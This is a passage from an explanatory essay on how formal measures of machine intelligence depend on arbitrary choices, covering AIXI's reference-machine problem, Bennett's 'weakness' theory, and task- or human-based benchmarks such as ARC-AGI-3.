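The mixture ξ' is also universal, so the right-hand side is an average over all machines that puts at least 99.95% of its weight on one of them. Young's theorem is about predicting sequences, but the same argument works for AIXI's environments, so the dogmatic prior is also an average over all machines.

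So averaging only replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a hyperprior, as Young acknowledges. Machines, like environments, cannot all be given equal weight. Young also concludes that if some class of natural machines is especially good for induction, its definition has to restrict the weights, because arbitrary weights lead back to the full set of universal mixtures.

For an agent, even opposite biases need not cancel out. Suppose that in the two-armed bandit, 45% of the weight is on worlds where pulling the right arm leads to zero reward forever, 45% is on worlds where pulling the left arm does, and 10% is on worlds without a trap. If AIXI first pulls left and receives a reward of 0.4, this rules out a trap on the left and raises the probability of one on the right to about 82%. The expected value of pulling right is now at most 0.18, so AIXI keeps pulling left. If it had pulled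 right first and received 0.4, it would have kept pulling right for the same reason.

Young's method is more useful for learning from a collection of separate sequences. After each sequence, it updates the machines' weights by the usual rule. If the true source starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the average's total loss over the collection is less than 10 bits above the true source's, which is less than 0.001 bits per sequence for 10,000 sequences. However, this limit on prediction loss does not help an agent that never pulls the right arm.

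### Short compilers in both directions

A more modest rule accepts only machines that are close to a familiar machine U. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that U and the new machine can each run the other's programs with few extra bits. This should limit how far anyone can favour strange environments by giving them very short programs.

Leike and Hutter also derived upper bounds on these compiler lengths for their own bad machines. In the table below, K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which U can simulate itself, and K(m), K(π) and K(ε) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the agent's lifetime m, the dogmatic policy π and ε. The table also includes Müller's U_bad for comparison, with U_nice as U.

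| Machine | Extra bits it needs to run U | Extra bits U needs to run it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U_bad | 1 | about 1,000,000 |
| Indifference prior, lifetime of m steps | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |

The rule excludes U_bad. It also excludes the machine that produces the indifference prior, unless the agent's lifetime is short. For example, a limit of 100 bits excludes the indifference prior's machine if the agent lives for more than 100 steps.

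The dogmatic machine is much harder to exclude. For ε = 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run U (8 in the version described earlier, which gives the trap a smaller share of the weight). U can run the dogmatic machine with little more than K(U) bits, the number needed to describe an ordinary machine, because a policy such as "always pull left" and the number 0.01 both take very few bits to describe. A limit loose enough to admit other ordinary machines would probably admit the dogmatic machine too.

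Lowering the limit below 7 bits doesn't help much either. AIXI obeys the dogma as long as it expects more than ε from obeying, and in the bandit it expects 0.4, so an ε of 1/4 is small enough and requires only two bits. Even a one-bit limit would allow dogmas that hold whenever obeying is worth more than 1/2. Compiler length is a good measure of how much a predictor can lose by changing machines, but this agent can lose more than half of its reward from a two-bit change.

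The rule is also circular. It needs a machine U to start from, so, as Leike and Hutter point out, it moves the choice of machine to U. Someone who applies the same rule starting from the dogmatic machine will find that U is close to it. The compiler lengths are the same two numbers whichever machine comes first, so they are no reason to call one of the two unnatural.

### The universe as the machine

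Özkural tries to avoid an arbitrary starting point by using the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it, for example as photons of different frequencies. The prior probability of a device M falls exponentially with its volume V(M), in proportion to

e^(−λ·V(M))

where λ is a constant.

This proposal gives a reason to reject some strange machines. Raatikainen objected to algorithmic information theory because one can list the computable functions in a bizarre order, and so build a reference machine full of useless information. Özkural replies that a physical device would need space to store that order. The same reply seems to work against the dogmatic prior, since a device that simulates a world with a trap needs extra parts to check every action against the policy.

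But physics leaves several choices open. Özkural proposes six measures besides volume, based on energy and on action (energy multiplied by time), and the measures may rank devices differently. Someone also has to decide what counts as emitting a message and which frequency stands for which symbol, which brings back the problem of encoding.

The value of the constant λ matters greatly. Özkural favours measuring volume in Planck units and calls λ = 1 the unbiased choice, though a smaller value may be preferable for physical reasons. A cubic micrometre, roughly the volume of a bacterium, contains about 2 × 10⁸⁶ of these units. With λ = 1, adding that volume to a device divides its probability by a number with about 10⁸⁶ digits, which no realistic amount of evidence could offset.

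Özkural concedes another drawback, which is that the universe is the lowest-level computer possible and science has not yet fully described how it computes. The proposal also builds in the laws of physics, which a general learner is supposed to discover.

That last objection is weaker against a test of intelligence, because the test's designer may know more than the agents being tested. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, hold that there is no canonical universal machine. But they suggest that anyone using a complex reference machine should make it closely resemble the real world, so that a task's weight in the test reflects how likely it is in reality. They chose a very simple machine for their own first tests because a realistic one is far harder to develop. A realistic machine would also narrow what the score measures, from success in computable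 environments generally to success in worlds like ours.

### Symmetric priors

Leike and Hutter asked what other properties a good machine should have. Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose symmetry as one such property in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and pair each environment with a twin in which every reward has the opposite sign. A machine is symmetric if the shortest programs for an environment and its twin always have the same length.

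On a symmetric machine, a policy that ignores its rewards scores 0, because it loses in each environment's twin what it gains in the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is a score of ½. A random policy also scores ½, which Leike and Hutter consider a natural value to fix.

Legg and Veness used the first bit of each program to determine whether to reverse the rewards. Alexander and Hutter later proved that, with a suitable encoding of histories, adding this one bit makes any universal machine symmetric.

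The requirement does exclude some bad results. "Do nothing" ignores its rewards, so it can no longer score close to 1. Symmetry also weakens the simple dogmatic prior. Each environment where deviating leads to reward 0 forever has a twin where deviating leads to reward 1 forever. If the original mixture is symmetric, an agent that obeys never gets evidence for one over the other. In the bandit with ε = 0.1, pulling the right arm is then worth at least 0.45, more than the 0.4 from the left arm, so AIXI tries the right arm and discovers that it gives 0.9.

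However, a slightly different trap works even on a symmetric machine. Suppose that deviating on or after the second step leads to reward 0 forever if the agent's first reward was below ½, and to reward 1 forever if it was above ½. Exchanging every reward r for 1 − r leaves this environment unchanged, so a symmetric machine can give it almost any weight. If AIXI first pulls the left arm and receives 0.4, it again expects reward 0 forever from pulling the right arm. The indifference prior can also be made symmetric, and it then gives every policy, including AIXI's, the same score of ½.

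### Keeping only what holds on every machine

Müller later stopped looking for the right machine. *Law without law* (2017) develops a theory of physics in which algorithmic probability gives the chances of what an observer will experience next. Any universal machine may be used as long as it stays fixed, and a statement is a prediction of the theory only if it holds on every universal machine. In *Realism about the external world* (2026), McQueen and Müller debate a recent version of this theory and keep the same rule.

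Some statements do hold on every machine, because the probabilities that two universal machines give to a sequence differ by at most a constant factor, however long the sequence is. By contrast, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is about 400 million times as likely as a fair coin to land heads 1,000 times in a row, and this factor grows with every further head. So if a computable regularity has held for long enough, every universal machine gives a high probability that it will continue. The length required depends on the machine, so the theory makes predictions mainly about long strings.

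*Law without law* defends this restriction with an imaginary dialogue. A physicist used to exact predictions finds it hard to accept that quantum theory gives only probabilities. A second physicist, used to probabilities, then finds it hard to accept a theory that gives only a set of possible probabilities. The answer to both is that nature may not have enough structure to determine anything more. Renaming symbols is not a problem for this approach. Exchanging zeros and ones, for example, turns each machine's prior into another machine's, so the set of all priors stays the same.

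Applied to AIXI, the criterion keeps the on-policy guarantee, which holds on every machine, but rules out every comparison between policies. If two policies at some point act differently while future rewards still count, each does better than the other in its own "buddy" environment from the proof about Pareto optimality. For each of these environments, some universal mixture puts nearly all its weight there. Each policy therefore scores higher than the other on some machine, even if one is AIXI's and the other repeats a single action forever.

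## Bennett's bound on intelligence without an interpreter

Müller's criterion does not allow comparisons between policies. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, wants to keep those comparisons and drop program length instead. He argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2024) that AIXI's dependence on a reference machine is one case of a wider mistake, judging software apart from whatever interprets it.

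### Computational dualism

Let f₁ be a program, f₂ the interpreter that runs it, and f₃ the world in which it succeeds or fails. The outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)). In a later survey, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), f₂ maps programs to behaviour, and f₃ maps behaviour to 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Suppose a program outputs a single 1, which makes one robot turn left and another turn right. If the exit is on the left, the program succeeds in the first robot and fails in the second, so it makes no sense to call the program alone good or bad. Bennett calls the idea of an intelligent program "computational dualism", after René Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind moves the body through the pineal gland. Bennett says AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

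The analogy fits AIXI only loosely, and Bennett admits to "significant abuse of notation". AIXI's policy already gives an action for every history, so it corresponds to the behaviour f₂(f₁), and any hardware that followed the policy correctly would take the same actions. The reference machine sets the prior, and so determines which policy counts as AIXI, but it doesn't run the policy. The argument does still apply to program length, which is a property of a program's form and so has no fixed relation to the program's success.

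Bennett's remedy is to describe the mind as part of the world, with the laws of nature as the interpreter of everything. The idea comes from enactivism, the view in cognitive science that thinking includes what a body does with its surroundings, such as working out a sum with pen and paper. Others have tried to put the agent inside its world while keeping the AIXI framework. Bennett's approach requires a way to compare behaviours without using program length.

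### Weakness

The theory starts with a set of states of the world. A declarative program is any set of states, and it is true in the states it contains. A vocabulary is a set of these programs, usually finite, that some body or machine can express. A statement is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true at once.

A simple example is a world with four states: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. The vocabulary has four programs, *red*, *blue*, *square* and *circle*, each true in two of the states. This gives nine statements: the empty one, the four single programs, and four pairs such as {red, square}. The set {red, blue} is not a statement because no state makes both programs true.

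The extension of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, including the statement itself. A statement's weakness is the size of its extension. {red} has a weakness of 3, because {red}, {red, square} and {red, circle} contain it. {red, square} has a weakness of 1.

A task consists of inputs and correct outputs, where an output is any statement that contains an input. A policy is also a statement. If I is the set of inputs, O the set of correct outputs, and E stands for an extension, a policy π is correct when

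E_I ∩ E_π = O

In other words, the outputs that π permits for these inputs are exactly the correct ones.

Suppose a robot that paints shapes has so far received only squares, and the correct response was to paint them red. The input is {square} and the only correct output is {red, square}. Two policies fit, {red} and {red, square}. If a circle arrives next, the first policy permits painting it red, while the second permits no output. Bennett's rule is to choose the weakest correct policy, which here is {red}.

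{red} is also the shorter policy, but a shorter policy is not always weaker. Bennett gives the example "all things are blue crabs", which is short but far from weak.

### How many tasks a policy fits

The case for the rule first appeared in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023). A learner knows a small task and will face a larger one, which adds inputs and keeps the correct outputs it already had. The learner doesn't know which larger task is coming, so Bennett makes all tasks equally probable. According to the paper, the probability that a policy fits the larger task is

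2^(outputs it permits outside the known task) / 2^(all outputs outside the known task)

In the example, six of the nine statements lie outside the known task. The policy {red} permits two of them, {red} itself and {red, circle}, and {red, square} permits none. The formula therefore gives 4/64 for {red} and 1/64 for {red, square}. Policies that fit the same data permit the same outputs inside the known task, so a policy with a larger extension always permits more outside it.

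In the thesis *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) credits Nora Belrose with finding a counting error in the original proof. The error matters in the robot example, where there are 255 ways to add one or more of the other eight statements to the task as inputs. For each way, a policy is correct only if the correct outputs are exactly those it permits. So {red} and {red, square} each fit 255 larger tasks, and neither has an advantage. For example, only {red} fits a larger task in which circles should be painted red, and only {red, square} fits one in which no output is correct for a circle.

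The thesis repairs the proof by treating tasks with the same correct outputs as one task, on the grounds that they have the same goal in different circumstances. Then {red} fits three larger tasks and {red, square} fits one. (The formula would give four and one, but one of the four combinations cannot occur, because any inputs that allow the output {red} also allow {red, circle}.) The weaker policy now fits more tasks, but only because of a decision about which tasks count as the same.

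### The upper bound

So far the vocabulary has been fixed. To compare vocabularies, Bennett defines the utility of a task in a given vocabulary as the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs for the task. For the robot, this is 3 − 1 = 2. Bennett's upper-bound proposition is that the most intelligent choice for any task is a vocabulary that maximises utility, together with the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary.

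Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. The weakest correct policy is the most likely to generalise, by the theorem above. Utility measures how weak a correct policy can be in a given vocabulary, and it is highest when the vocabulary contains every declarative program. A learner that had this vocabulary and chose the weakest correct policy would therefore generalise as well as any learner could.

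Bennett's bound is a different kind of limit from AIXI's, because AIXI has to find out by acting which actions earn reward, whereas a task in Bennett's sense already specifies which outputs are correct. In the two-armed bandit, such a task would specify whether to pull the right arm, which the dogmatic AIXI never finds out. So even if the bound is sound, it replaces only AIXI's account of learning from examples and does not cover when to explore.

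### The experiments

In the 2023 experiment, Bennett had a program learn binary addition and multiplication from strings of eight bits, four of input and four of output. For each operation, sixteen strings follow the rule. At the start of each trial, Bennett chose one bit and deleted it from copies of all sixteen, and the task was to restore the full strings. The program then saw 4 to 14 examples and built two policies from formulas of propositional logic, the weakest and the shortest that fit the examples. A policy succeeded only if it reproduced exactly the right sixteen strings. Each setting had 75 to 256 trials.

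| Operation | Examples seen | Success rate of weakest policy | Success rate of shortest policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest policy succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest, an improvement of 10% to 400%. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) incorrectly gives the improvement as 110–500%. The fivefold ratio comes from the setting with the lowest success rates, and the difference for addition with six examples is well within the margin of error. With 14 examples the advantage is large and clear.

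This is decent evidence that weakness beats brevity for arithmetic written in propositional logic. It is weaker evidence against AIXI, because AIXI measures length in a general programming language, where a program for addition is very short. It also can't test the theorem's main assumption, because two arithmetic operations are not a uniform sample of tasks.

Bennett (2026) reports a newer test, using neural networks, in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*. The paper renames weakness "freedom" and estimates it from how many of twelve possible outputs a trained network produces in each context. Some outputs were far more common than others in the training data, but all twelve were equally common in the test. In each of 30 simulated worlds, Bennett used two methods to pick one of 48 trained networks. The first picked the network with the best score on data like the training data. The second ranked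 the networks within 3% of that score by an estimate based on freedom.

Choosing networks by freedom raised the share of test targets hit within eight attempts from 31.7% to 38.9%, with better results in 29 of the 30 worlds. But this method had access to unlabelled contexts from the test, and it usually picked networks trained with more attempts per example. When Bennett compared only networks with identical training settings, the gain shrank to about 0.6 percentage points. The test also favours variety by design, since it makes rare outputs as common as the rest. On data like the training data, the networks chosen for freedom did slightly worse, at 76.5% against 78.7%.

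### Does equal weighting avoid a choice?

Bennett defends the uniform distribution as the only impartial one. The environment determines what exists, but any other distribution would imply that it also "prefers" some goals to others. In the thesis, Bennett calls every alternative an unnecessary assumption. Bennett accepts that another rule may do better on hand-picked tasks, but argues that it must then do worse across all tasks.

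The no-free-lunch theorems, which critics have also used against the Legg-Hutter score, treat all tasks as equally likely, as Bennett's theorem does, but reach the opposite conclusion, that no method beats any other on average. Schaffer's 1994 version, which *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* recounts, covers every learning bias, including a preference for weak policies. The tie at 255 tasks each is a small example of this result, and Bennett's theorem avoids it only by merging tasks, which changes how much weight each one gets. Rao, Gordon and Spears replied to Schaffer in 1995 that the learning tasks in our universe are not uniformly distributed. That reply can be used to defend Occam's razor but not Bennett's theorem, which assumes a uniform distribution.

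Bill Hibbard brought the problem to formal measures of intelligence in 2009, with a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of the Legg-Hutter score. A small case shows how such results arise. Suppose an agent lives for three steps, has two actions, and receives a reward of 0 or 1 after each step. Give equal weight to every way of assigning rewards to its possible sequences of actions. Whatever the agent has done and seen so far, half of the remaining assignments reward its next action. Every policy therefore averages 1/2 per step, so the score can't rank agents.

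Impartiality also leaves open which possibilities should get equal weight. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap raised this objection to uniform distributions, and *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) discusses it. Suppose a coin has landed heads ten times. If every sequence of eleven tosses started with equal weight, the probability of another head is still 1/2. Laplace's rule, which starts with equal weight on every possible bias of the coin, makes it 11/12. Both priors weight their possibilities equally, but only the second makes it possible to learn from the tosses.

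Bennett reports a similar reversal in the 2026 paper. Freedom there is the number of non-empty sets of outputs that a model permits in each context, multiplied across contexts. Suppose there are four contexts and six possible outputs. Model A permits all six outputs in one context and one in each of the others, so its freedom is 63 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 63. Model B permits two outputs in every context, so its freedom is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If the future demands are a random non-empty set of outputs in every context, B is more likely to meet them all. But if the only demand is for one output in one context, drawn uniformly from the 24 possible context-output pairs, A can meet 9 of them and B only 8. Bennett's theorem uses the first kind of demand, and impartiality gives no reason to prefer it to the second.

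### One extra word

Weakness also depends on the vocabulary, much as program length depends on the reference machine. Suppose the robot now sorts shapes and has two examples, a red square it should accept and a blue circle it should reject. The policies {red} and {square} both fit, and both have a weakness of 3. They differ on red circles and blue squares.

If the vocabulary gains one program that is true only of blue squares, two more statements contain *square*, so {square} has a weakness of 5 while {red} stays at 3. The robot should then choose {square} and accept blue squares. If the extra program is true only of red circles instead, {red} has a weakness of 5 and the robot should accept red circles. The world and the examples are the same in both cases. Bennett acknowledges that changing the language changes the value of freedom, and says that comparisons require one fixed language.

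Bennett's bound removes the dependence on a reference machine by including every program. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* argues that simplicity then becomes meaningless, because every statement, such as one describing a red square, has a single program that is true in exactly the same states. Every policy can therefore be one program long.

But this rewriting also changes weakness. Four states allow 16 programs, of which eight are true of a red square. Any selection of the other six can be added to the statement {red, square}, so its weakness is 2⁶ = 64. Any selection of the other seven can be added to the statement that contains only the special program for red squares, so its weakness is 2⁷ = 128. The two statements are true in the same state. Bennett's proof treats their extensions as equal, but they differ by the definition of extension. Weakness therefore depends partly on form even when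 the vocabulary is complete.

A complete vocabulary doesn't help the sorting robot either. {red} and {square} tie again, because swapping red circles with blue squares turns one policy into the other and leaves the set of all programs unchanged.

Bennett takes the real world to have infinitely many states. A complete vocabulary then contains infinitely many programs, so counting no longer ranks policies in general. Equal weighting also becomes impossible, as it is for AIXI's environments and, according to *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), for interactive tasks. For continuous languages, Bennett replaces counting with a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to infinite sets. Someone then has to choose the measure, as someone has to choose AIXI's reference machine.

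Bennett accepts that no one can attain the bound in practice. Physical systems have finite vocabularies, and a very large vocabulary could make tasks intractable. Bennett therefore advises builders to seek high utility while keeping the vocabulary small. Builders still have to decide which programs to include, and in the sorting example a single extra program determined which shapes the robot accepts.

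## Measures tied to chosen tasks or to human performance

Builders who follow Bennett's advice still have to decide what goes into the vocabulary. Other researchers accept that such a choice is necessary and prefer to make it explicitly, by naming the tasks that count or the people whose performance sets the standard. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid this because they thought a definition of intelligence should not be limited to particular environments or goals.

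### Stated goals and environments

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, kept the form of the Legg-Hutter score but let the user supply the weights. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as the capability to achieve goals in environments, relative to a distribution over environments and a distribution over goals. If p(μ) is the weight of environment μ and q(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, one can write the measure as

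Σ p(μ)·q(g, μ)·V

where V is how well the agent achieves g in μ. For example, if kitchens have 80% of the weight and cooking has 75% of the weight within kitchens, then cooking in kitchens makes up 60% of the score.

The definition was meant to describe people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised. Goertzel later explained that it allows measures of complexity other than the Solomonoff prior, whose weights always shrink exponentially.

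The two distributions take the place of the reference machine. The definition allows bad distributions, such as ones that put nearly all the weight on worlds with a dogmatic trap. But a reader can see a stated weight such as "60% cooking" and object to it, while the weight a universal machine gives to cooking can't be read from its table of instructions.

### A test that adapts to the agent

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that could score any agent, fast or slow, and give a usable result whenever the examiner stopped it. They estimated that about 16 environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would account for about 95% of the weight in the Legg-Hutter score, and that many of these would be useless for telling agents apart.

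Their "anytime" test therefore admits only environments that meet two conditions. Whatever has happened so far, the agent must still be able to change its total reward within a set number of steps. An agent that acts at random must also average a reward of 0, on a scale from −1 to 1. The trap from the dogmatic prior meets neither condition, because no action matters after the first deviation, and a random agent would soon deviate and receive the worst reward from then on. The test still allows environments with choices that cannot be undone.

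The test also replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure, the length of an environment's program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. With base-2 logarithms, a 20-bit program whose longest response takes 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30.

The agent starts with the simplest environments and a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, the test multiplies the complexity level by 1 + r/2, where r is the agent's average reward in that environment, so the level falls if r is negative. The time limit grows by half after every environment, and no environment appears twice. The final score is the average of all the rewards.

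The effect of an agent's speed on its score depends on when the examiner stops the test. Suppose a person needs a full second to act. The time limit stays below one second for the first 35 environments, so the person scores 0 in each. Those environments together take less than three seconds. A ten-minute test has time for about 48 environments, so the person's score cannot exceed 13/48, or about 0.27, while a very fast agent could score up to 1. The early zeros matter less in a longer test.

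The examiner still has to supply a universal reference machine, along with a complexity function and a length for the test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the choice of machine to matter less as the test gets longer, but they do not prove a limit on its effect.

### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring skill at all. A developer can get high skill at any known task by building in the answer or by training on unlimited data. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, instead measures how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. For one task and one course of training, the system earns

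value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula weights each successful course of training by its probability, then averages over the tasks in a chosen scope. "Value" is how much the examiner cares about the task. The last three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before training.
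- Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part still missing from the initial system and the shortest program that does best in training.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task whose shortest solution has 100 bits. The first starts with 20 bits of the solution and receives 30 in training, with 40 still missing. Its ratio of missing bits to supplied bits is 40/50, or 0.8. The second starts with 70 bits and receives 10, with 10 still missing, so its ratio is 10/80, or 0.125. The first system counts as more than six times as intelligent on this task, although both perform equally well.

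Chollet also disagrees with the preference for short programs. Suppose a learner has seen that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above 0" fits both. If the next point, −0.1, turns out to be "true", that rule fails, while a longer program that copies the answer of the nearest known point succeeds. The example is weak evidence, however, because the longer program would get −0.1 wrong if the short rule were correct.

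In this measure, the scope and the values of the tasks mostly determine how much each task counts, as the reference machine does in the Legg-Hutter score. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". But the measure still depends on a reference machine, because its fractions are ratios of Kolmogorov complexities, which the definition measures on a fixed universal machine. If that machine has the solution to a task built in, the solution may be only two bits long, and the fractions then give little information about learning. Bennett objects to both measures for this reason.

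Chollet recommends human tasks as the scope, because human intelligence is itself specialised. A physically fit person can run, swim and climb, but cannot survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of cities, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. They can find their way around in two dimensions but not in four. Chollet concludes that "universal intelligence" is the wrong goal for AI research. These examples show that people would do badly on many computable tasks, but not that a scale covering all those tasks is impossible. Legg and Hutter could accept that people would do badly on them.

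### How the weights decide a ranking

Suppose agent A succeeds at 90% of board games and 40% of conversations, and agent B succeeds at 60% of board games and 80% of conversations.

| Weight on board games | A's score | B's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 65% | 70% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 65% |

B leads if board games have less than 4/7 (about 57%) of the weight, and A leads if they have more. No further testing could show which weight is right. A user of Goertzel's measure would have to state the weight, so readers could see why one agent led, but they could still disagree with the choice of weight.

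Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a similar case with four imaginary agents. If only the most complex environments count, one of the four comes last, with an average reward of 0.15 against 0.2 for the others. If simple environments count most, as in the Legg-Hutter score, the same agent comes second.

The choice of tasks also affects whether AIXI ranks first. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the Legg-Hutter score to tasks of "current and future human interest". They warn that giving all other tasks zero weight would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. One reason is that AIXI would still plan for the excluded environments. If only three games counted, an agent that considered just those three could outscore AIXI, which might spend moves testing whether it was in some other environment.

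A soft restriction gives human tasks more weight without excluding other tasks. Putting 99.9% of the weight on human tasks and 0.1% on the original mixture produces another universal mixture, by the same blending that Leike and Hutter used for the dogmatic prior. This new mixture has its own AIXI, which gets the highest score under it. A soft restriction therefore amounts to choosing a reference machine, though for reasons that people can discuss.

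### People as the standard

Many definitions of AGI use human performance as the standard. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework with five levels defined by percentiles of human performance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as separating depth, or performance on particular tasks, from breadth across tasks. Genewein and colleagues base their definition of AGI on the framework's "Competent AGI" level.

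*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures ten abilities, using tests that psychologists developed for people. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's test results correlate. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

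| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one choice among many. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 51. They also warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, which would severely limit what it could do. They recommend reporting all ten results alongside the total.

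Naming a short list of tasks also has an advantage, because some comparisons then do not depend on the weights. In the table, GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weighting of them can put GPT-4 ahead. No policy has this kind of lead over another across all computable environments, because every policy is Pareto optimal there. Comparing A and B above still requires weights, because each is better at something.

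A scale that ends at the level of a well-educated adult measures little of what more capable systems can do. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025. In October 2026, an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long certain computations must take, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Such a result could not raise a mathematics score that was already full. AIXI's scale, by contrast, continues past human level.

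*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the psychological approach highly for its long history of test construction and its precise reference group. The one important gap it finds is that the definition leaves open whether an AI may wait for prompts or has to act on its own.

The human standard also changes over time because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, people become more capable as their technology and education improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Their definition of superintelligence therefore limits its human experts to the technology of 2010. They also considered calling a system superintelligent when adding a large group of people no longer improves its performance, but decided against it, partly because people working with AI might become far more capable, which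 would raise the standard. Under either definition, someone has to choose which tools the people in the comparison may use.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests put part of Chollet's measure into practice. Chollet (2026) introduced the third version in March, when people could solve all of its environments and the best AI systems scored below 1%. This version consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The games avoid language and assume only basic ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects and simple geometry.

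According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark scores each level by dividing the human number of actions by the AI's number and squaring the result. A system that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%. Thinking between actions does not affect the score.

But someone has to decide which human sets the baseline. At first it was the second-best player. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, then switched to the median player, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player 15, the system with 20 actions moves from 25% to 56% without playing any differently. (The actual change, together with a higher cap on each level's score, raised results by only about half a percentage point.)

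The statement that people solve 100% of the environments means only that at least two participants solved each one. On the 25 public environments, participants succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. In one of them, only 2 of 14 players finished. A randomly chosen adult would therefore probably fall well short of the "human" result.

AI systems improved quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI then ran its model with settings that kept its reasoning between steps and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model then scored 38.3%, ahead of Opus 5. As with A and B, the order depended on a choice by the examiner, in this case about software.

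ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with a similar set-up, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

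AI has therefore passed the typical successful player on the foundation's measure of learning efficiency. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but does not claim that the model is AGI, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. The test also covers only part of Chollet's formula, because it counts experience within each game but not what the system knew before it started.

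### How fixed tests wear out

That omission matters once a test's format is public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though the results cannot show what data Anthropic used. Chollet's formula would count such training as priors and lower the score, but an examiner who sees only the actions cannot make that correction.

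Tests also become less useful as systems really improve. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test covering many academic disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That result allowed the use of tools, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the best models had gone from answering few of the questions to answering most of them in under two years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months. Once several systems score near 100%, a test can no longer rank them or show how much further they could improve.

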